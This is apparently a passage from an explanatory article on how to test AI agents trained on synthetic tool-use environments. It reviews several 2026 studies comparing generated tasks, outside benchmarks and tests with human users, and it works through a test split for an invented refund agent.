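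Hodel acknowledges that the generalized puzzle is just the set of pairs that the generator can produce and the verifier accepts. This set may leave out examples that a person would consider part of the puzzle, and may include some that people can't solve. For six puzzles, the verifier fails on one of ARC's original examples. For five others, the originals contained errors or Hodel slightly changed the rule. A researcher who trained and tested a model only on the generated pairs would not discover these differences.

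Hodel's generators can also vary the difficulty, for example by limiting the number of objects in a grid. A researcher can then train a model on easy pairs and test it on hard ones. This is a stricter test than a random split, but each puzzle's rule stays the same. Hodel distinguishes generalizing to harder pairs from solving different puzzles, which he considers much more relevant.

### Levels of testing

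A developer can move away from the generator in steps. The refund agent might face the following tests.

| Level | Example | What stays the same as in training |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | Another cracked kettle, with a different customer and price | Kind of request, tools, rules, checker |
| New task families | Gift-card refunds, if training had none | Tools, rules, usually the checker |
| New tools or environments | Another shop with other functions and rules | Often the generator and the task format |
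| Independent benchmarks | Customer-service tasks by another research group | Sometimes the prompt or tool format |
| Real use | Customers who want their money back | Nothing, except by luck |

At the second level, the number of families matters more than the number of tasks. Suppose an agent's success rate varies between families with a standard deviation of 20 points. An estimate of its average success rate over all such families, based on a test of ten, has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, however many tasks each family contains.

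The line between a new task and a new environment can be hard to draw. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a position paper, draw it according to what the agent experiences. A new task changes the goal, the constraints or the starting conditions. A new environment changes the available actions, what they do, what the agent observes or what feedback it gets. To compare two environments E and E′, they define the distance

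$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

where z stands for the observations, actions and feedback over H steps, Π is a set of policies used as probes, and D measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the distance is zero, no probe can tell the environments apart. A second refund shop that ran on different database software but behaved identically would therefore not count as new.

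The measure is more useful for ruling out novelty than for confirming it. If the second shop only relabelled the fields in its tools' replies, the distance would be large even though processing a refund would be much the same. The developer still has to judge whether the difference matters for the work.

### A different winner at each level

Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison across levels in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write small programs as tools and to call them. The training tasks came from 13 families in Reasoning Gym, the library that Egashira and colleagues used for their arithmetic experiments. They tested the model on harder tasks from the same families, tasks from ten new families in the library, questions about very long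 tables (TabMWP-Hard) and questions about images (GQA).

The researchers compared this model with an untrained one that wrote its own tools and with two models trained on the outputs of larger models. All four have 4 billion parameters. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Training families | New families | Long tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.6 | 58.3 | 19.7 | 35.0 |
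| Learned from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | 92.2 | 63.2 | 3.0 | 26.1 |
| Learned from GPT-4.1 | 81.7 | 65.8 | 7.1 | 56.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 79.9 | 40.4 | 42.6 |

A developer who tested only on the training families would choose the model that learned from Qwen, but that model does worse than the untrained model on tables and images. The model trained with reinforcement learning does best on new families and tables, and the model that learned from GPT-4.1 does best on images. The Qwen-taught model's score drops 29 points on new families, which Tam and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Part of the drop is probably because the new families are harder, since the untrained model's score also falls, by 19 points.

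Which verifier gave better results also depended on the level of testing. For an 8-billion-parameter model, part of the reward came from a larger model that judged the quality of each tool. When the researchers let the smaller model judge its own tools instead, its score on new families rose from 81.7% to 85.9%, but its score fell from 79.4% to 74.7% on the training families and from 28.7% to 16.3% on images, slightly below the untrained model's 17.3%. The self-judging version did better on only one of the four tests, the one on new families.

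On BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark built by another group, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 45.1% to 48.6% and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 43.3% to 55.8%. So some of the skill carried over to tools the models hadn't written, though the larger model gained much more.

### What carried over from synthetic environments

Three other groups trained models entirely on synthetic tools and tested them on benchmarks by outsiders.

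In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present Agent World Model, a generator that used GPT-5 to write 1,000 environments, each with its own database, about 35 tools and ten tasks. They trained Qwen3 models on 526 of these. GPT-5 also supplied the reward by judging each episode, with help from a program that compared the database before and after each episode.

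*Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes COVERT, a generator that starts from simple tasks with a known correct tool call. It makes these tasks harder by adding irrelevant tools, vaguer requests or noisy tool outputs that leave the correct call unchanged. Other variants contain failed tools or incomplete requests, and a small model judges whether the agent detects the problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on the generated tasks with GRPO.

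Castellani and colleagues had a larger model attempt their synthetic tasks. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they continued the ordinary next-word training of small Qwen3 models on records of those attempts.

Overall scores rose in all three studies, but unevenly.

| Generator and model | Large gain | Little or no gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model, 8B | BFCL v3 tasks with few tool calls: 53.6% to 80.3% | BFCL v3 tasks with many tool calls: 43.9% to 45.0% |
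| COVERT, 14B | Recognizing that no tool fits: 69.3% to 81.2% | Tasks with several turns: 15.6% to 14.9% |
| SynthTools, 4B | BFCL "live" tasks: 43.2% to 53.8% | BFCL "non-live" tasks: 69.0% to 70.1% |

The gains were smallest on the long, multi-step tasks that deployers most want agents to do. In COVERT, this is because the simulated tools return a prepared output for the correct call and a generic error for any other, so no action affects the results of later ones. On ACEBench's agent tasks, which require longer sequences of actions, the COVERT models scored about a point lower after training than before. SynthTools reports no results on multi-turn tasks.

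Agent World Model has databases that change, and it produced some transfer to longer tasks. On τ²-bench, the success rate of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 26.4% to 33.5%. The largest model gained only 2 points, and its score on the retail part fell slightly. On MCP-Universe, which uses real services such as maps and financial data, the published percentages imply 179 tasks. The smallest model went from 11 solved tasks to 12, and the 8-billion-parameter model went from 12 to 20. The first gain is negligible, and the second could be partly chance.

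Some skills got worse because the training tasks didn't require them. Agent World Model contains no tasks that the agent should refuse, and its reward penalizes replies that aren't properly formatted tool calls. Its 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on the part of BFCL that tests whether a model avoids inappropriate calls. COVERT's training had the opposite emphasis, and its 14-billion-parameter model became better at recognizing irrelevant tools, but its score for recognizing relevant ones fell from 83.3% to 72.2%. Those percentages are consistent with only 18 test cases, so the drop may be a difference of two answers.

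The number of training environments also mattered. Training on ten made the 4-billion-parameter model much worse on the outside benchmarks, but training on 100 helped, and training on 526 helped more. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the ten environments. Adding tasks within those ten might not have solved the problem.

Training in these environments improved results on outside benchmarks despite their faults. A model that reviewed 100 of the environments reported bugs in 74% of them and judged 14% of the tasks impossible to complete. Cleaner environments might have led to more learning.

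Wang and colleagues also used the outside benchmarks to compare three verifiers. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on rewards from a judge that read only the record of the episode did not improve its success rate on τ²-bench. Using database checks alone raised it by 3 points, and using both raised it by 7. The comparison would not have been fair on generated tasks, because the researchers would have had to pick one of the three verifiers to grade them.

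### How independent the outside benchmarks were

None of these benchmarks is completely separate from the training that it tests.

| Study | Test | Connection with training |
|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | New families | Same library, with the same kind of exact answers |
| Tam and colleagues | Long tables | The researchers made this harder version themselves |
| Wang and colleagues | All three benchmarks | The researchers converted them to the tool interface used in training |
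| Xu and colleagues | BFCL v3 and ACEBench | Same system prompt as in training, and some of the same difficulties |
| Castellani and colleagues | ACEBench | The researchers had used 20 of its tools to test their simulator |

If a test uses the same format as the training tasks, that could account for much of a model's gain. A model that has practised the interface will make fewer formatting errors than one that hasn't, even if it has learned nothing about planning. This would fit the Agent World Model results on BFCL, where the model gained 27 points on the simplest tasks and 1 point on the hardest. More practice with simple calls would produce the same pattern, so the two explanations can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

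In the COVERT study, Xu and colleagues tested every model with a minimal prompt that lists the tools and gives no advice on handling problems. Another group's model, trained on 1.5 million recorded examples of tool use, scored 27.3% on ACEBench's special cases under this prompt, while the same model before that training scored 68.6%. Xu and colleagues think the drop probably reflects sensitivity to the prompt more than a lost ability. If so, the COVERT model may have had an advantage because it was trained with the test prompt. Running each benchmark with its original prompt as well would show how large any advantage is.

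A benchmark can be independent of one training set but not of another. EnvScaler, a generator that starts from existing task sets, produced an 8-billion-parameter model that beat Agent World Model's by 6 points on τ²-bench. But on BFCL v3 the EnvScaler model scored 36.8%, below the untrained model's 53.8%. Wang and colleagues, whose work competes with EnvScaler, suggest that its source tasks may overlap with τ²-bench, but they offer no direct evidence. Their converted interface might also have put the EnvScaler model at a disadvantage on BFCL.

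In SynthTools, Castellani and colleagues compare each trained model only with the same model before the extra training. The trained model scores higher in all 12 comparisons, by 1 to 11 points. But the researchers started from base models, which have had little training in following instructions, so ordinary instruction data might have produced some of the same improvement. A third model trained on an equal amount of other data would show how much the synthetic tools contributed. A good score on BFCL's live part, which the researchers regard as a test on real services, also doesn't show that an agent can handle a live service that changes or fails halfway through a task.

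Outside benchmarks have flawed checkers too, as Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit of BFCL v4 showed. Models may also have seen public benchmarks before training began, a possibility raised in the dispute over random rewards. An outside benchmark is still valuable because its checker is unlikely to accept the same mistakes that the training reward encouraged.

### People compared with simulated users

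The customers in τ-bench are language models, so a good score shows that an agent can serve that kind of customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people through an online platform to play the customer in the benchmark's 165 airline and retail tasks. Three separate groups completed the full set of tasks. The researchers also ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

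The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. That figure is the highest of 31, so chance may have raised it a little, but the overall direction is clear. The agent's success rate was below 63.6% with four models built to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' difficulty in following role-playing instructions, not to greater realism.

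People made the agent's job harder than simulated customers did. They wrote short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in 15%, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o playing the customer. They tended to reveal details gradually, while simulators often gave names and order numbers at once. When something went wrong, simulators were more likely than people to suggest another approach and less likely to complain.

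A simulator can still produce realistic success rates without sounding human. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with simulators and with people in each group. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the average gap was 10 points, slightly more than the 8 points between different groups of people. But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for how closely its communication style matched people's, while the groups of people scored 87.4 against each other. Developers should therefore check success rates and behaviour separately.

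Simulated customers also rated agents more favorably than people did on some questions. After each conversation, participants rated the agent, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by more than half the length of the scale, and its ratings of willingness to use the agent again were also much higher. But its ratings of whether the task was complete were slightly lower than people's, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings would not correct them.

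The benchmark's own reward was almost unrelated to the participants' verdicts. They considered 70.6% of the episodes with a reward of 0 successful, compared with 67% of those with a reward of 1. They considered the other 33% of the episodes with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. If the participants were always right and the reward accepted 63.6% of episodes, the reward's J would be about −0.04. The participants' ratings of efficiency and overall quality were also nearly the same for both rewards.

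The result shows that a rise in this reward is not evidence of happier customers, so a shop that cares about both should measure them separately. The reward may still be useful, because customers and benchmark designers have different standards. A customer may be happy with a refund that the rules forbid and unhappy with a correct refusal. The study also used the original version of τ-bench, which has known faults.

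The participants were still acting. They were mostly English-speaking Americans, they followed written instructions, and they had none of their own money at stake. A real customer with a late order may be less patient. The study therefore tests the simulators against people but does not reach the last level in the table of tests, and neither did any of the four training studies.

### Making simulated users more realistic

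Telling a simulator to act more like a person isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features of its behaviour moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

*Persona Policies*, the method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), automates the search for better instructions. It works in four steps:

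1. A program writes several personas for each task, such as a distracted commuter or a customer who distrusts the agent. The goal of the task stays the same.
2. Simulated users with these personas talk to an agent.
3. The system measures 19 features of each conversation, such as message length and how often the user pushes back. It scores the personas on how human they seem to a trained classifier and how well they cover the variety among real people.
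4. A language model edits the program, and the system keeps the versions with the best scores.

The successful instructions were more specific than "be impatient". They told the simulated user, for example, to leave the order number out of the first message or to answer only one question at a time.

The scores from this search have the same weakness as a checker that comes from the same source as the tasks. For the customer-service tasks, the human conversations used as the model of behaviour and the 19 features measured both came from the study by Zhou and colleagues. A good score could mean that the program had merely learned to satisfy those measurements. The researchers therefore also ran a blind test with 16 raters and 87 conversations. The raters judged the new simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator.

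Whether these simulated users produce better agents matters more than whether they sound human. The researchers fine-tuned one agent on successful conversations with default simulators and another on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first agent succeeded 29.5% of the time and the second 36.4%. The paper's headline gain of 23% is relative, and the absolute difference is 7 percentage points. If each agent had about half of the chats, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so chance could explain it. A task-by-task comparison was more favourable, with the second agent's odds of success about twice as high. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% of chats to 10.2%, which is also close to the limit of what chance could produce.

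These chats weren't entirely natural either, because a language model suggested directions to the participants as they typed and the interface revealed the facts of the task bit by bit. The results are encouraging enough to justify a larger trial, but developers can't yet skip tests with people.

### A split for the refund agent

The shop should decide on its test sets before it generates any training tasks. If it generates everything first and then splits at random, one version of a request can end up in training and another in the test set, and no kind of request will be held out of training entirely.

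| Test set | Who writes the requests | Who judges | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | The training generator | The training checker, and reviewers for 200 | 500 |
| New kinds | The same generator, with several kinds kept out of training | The training checker, and reviewers for a sample | 200 |
| Another shop | A second team, with its own tools and rules | That team's checker | 200 |
| Staff requests | Refund staff who haven't seen the generator | Goal records written by the staff | 150 |
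| Real requests | Customers | Reviewers | 300 |

The staff should base their requests on real cases they remember, including awkward ones. They should also write some requests that the agent ought to refuse, because results from training on Agent World Model suggest that an agent can lose this skill without practice. The developer should simulate customers with at least one language model that wasn't used in training. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for a broad comparison of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. If the two rankings differ, the shop should rely on the one from the tests with people.

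Old requests are a poor substitute for live ones, because past customers can't answer the agent's questions. In a short pilot, the agent can talk to current customers while a member of staff approves each refund before it takes effect. The shop must choose the 300 requests at random from all incoming ones. If staff pass on only the requests that look simple, the result applies only to those. A random sample of this size estimates the true success rate to within about 5 percentage points, even if the generator left out some kinds of request. Reviewing the sample costs $600.

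The training checker scores the generated requests and reviewers score the real ones, so a lower score on the real requests could come from the change in tasks or the change in verifier. To separate the two, reviewers also judge 200 episodes from the first set, which uses generated requests.

| Requests | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Training checker | 90% |
| Generated | Reviewers | 77% |
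| Real | Reviewers | 66% |

These figures continue the invented example, in which the agent skips some confirmations and succeeds on 40% of the kinds of request that the generator never makes. The checker accounts for 13 of the missing 24 points, and the difference between generated and real requests accounts for the other 11. Closing the first gap requires checking for the customer's confirmation, and closing the second requires adding new kinds of request to the generator.

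Once the developer uses failures from the pilot to improve the generator, the pilot requests are training data, so testing the next version of the agent requires a fresh sample of real requests.
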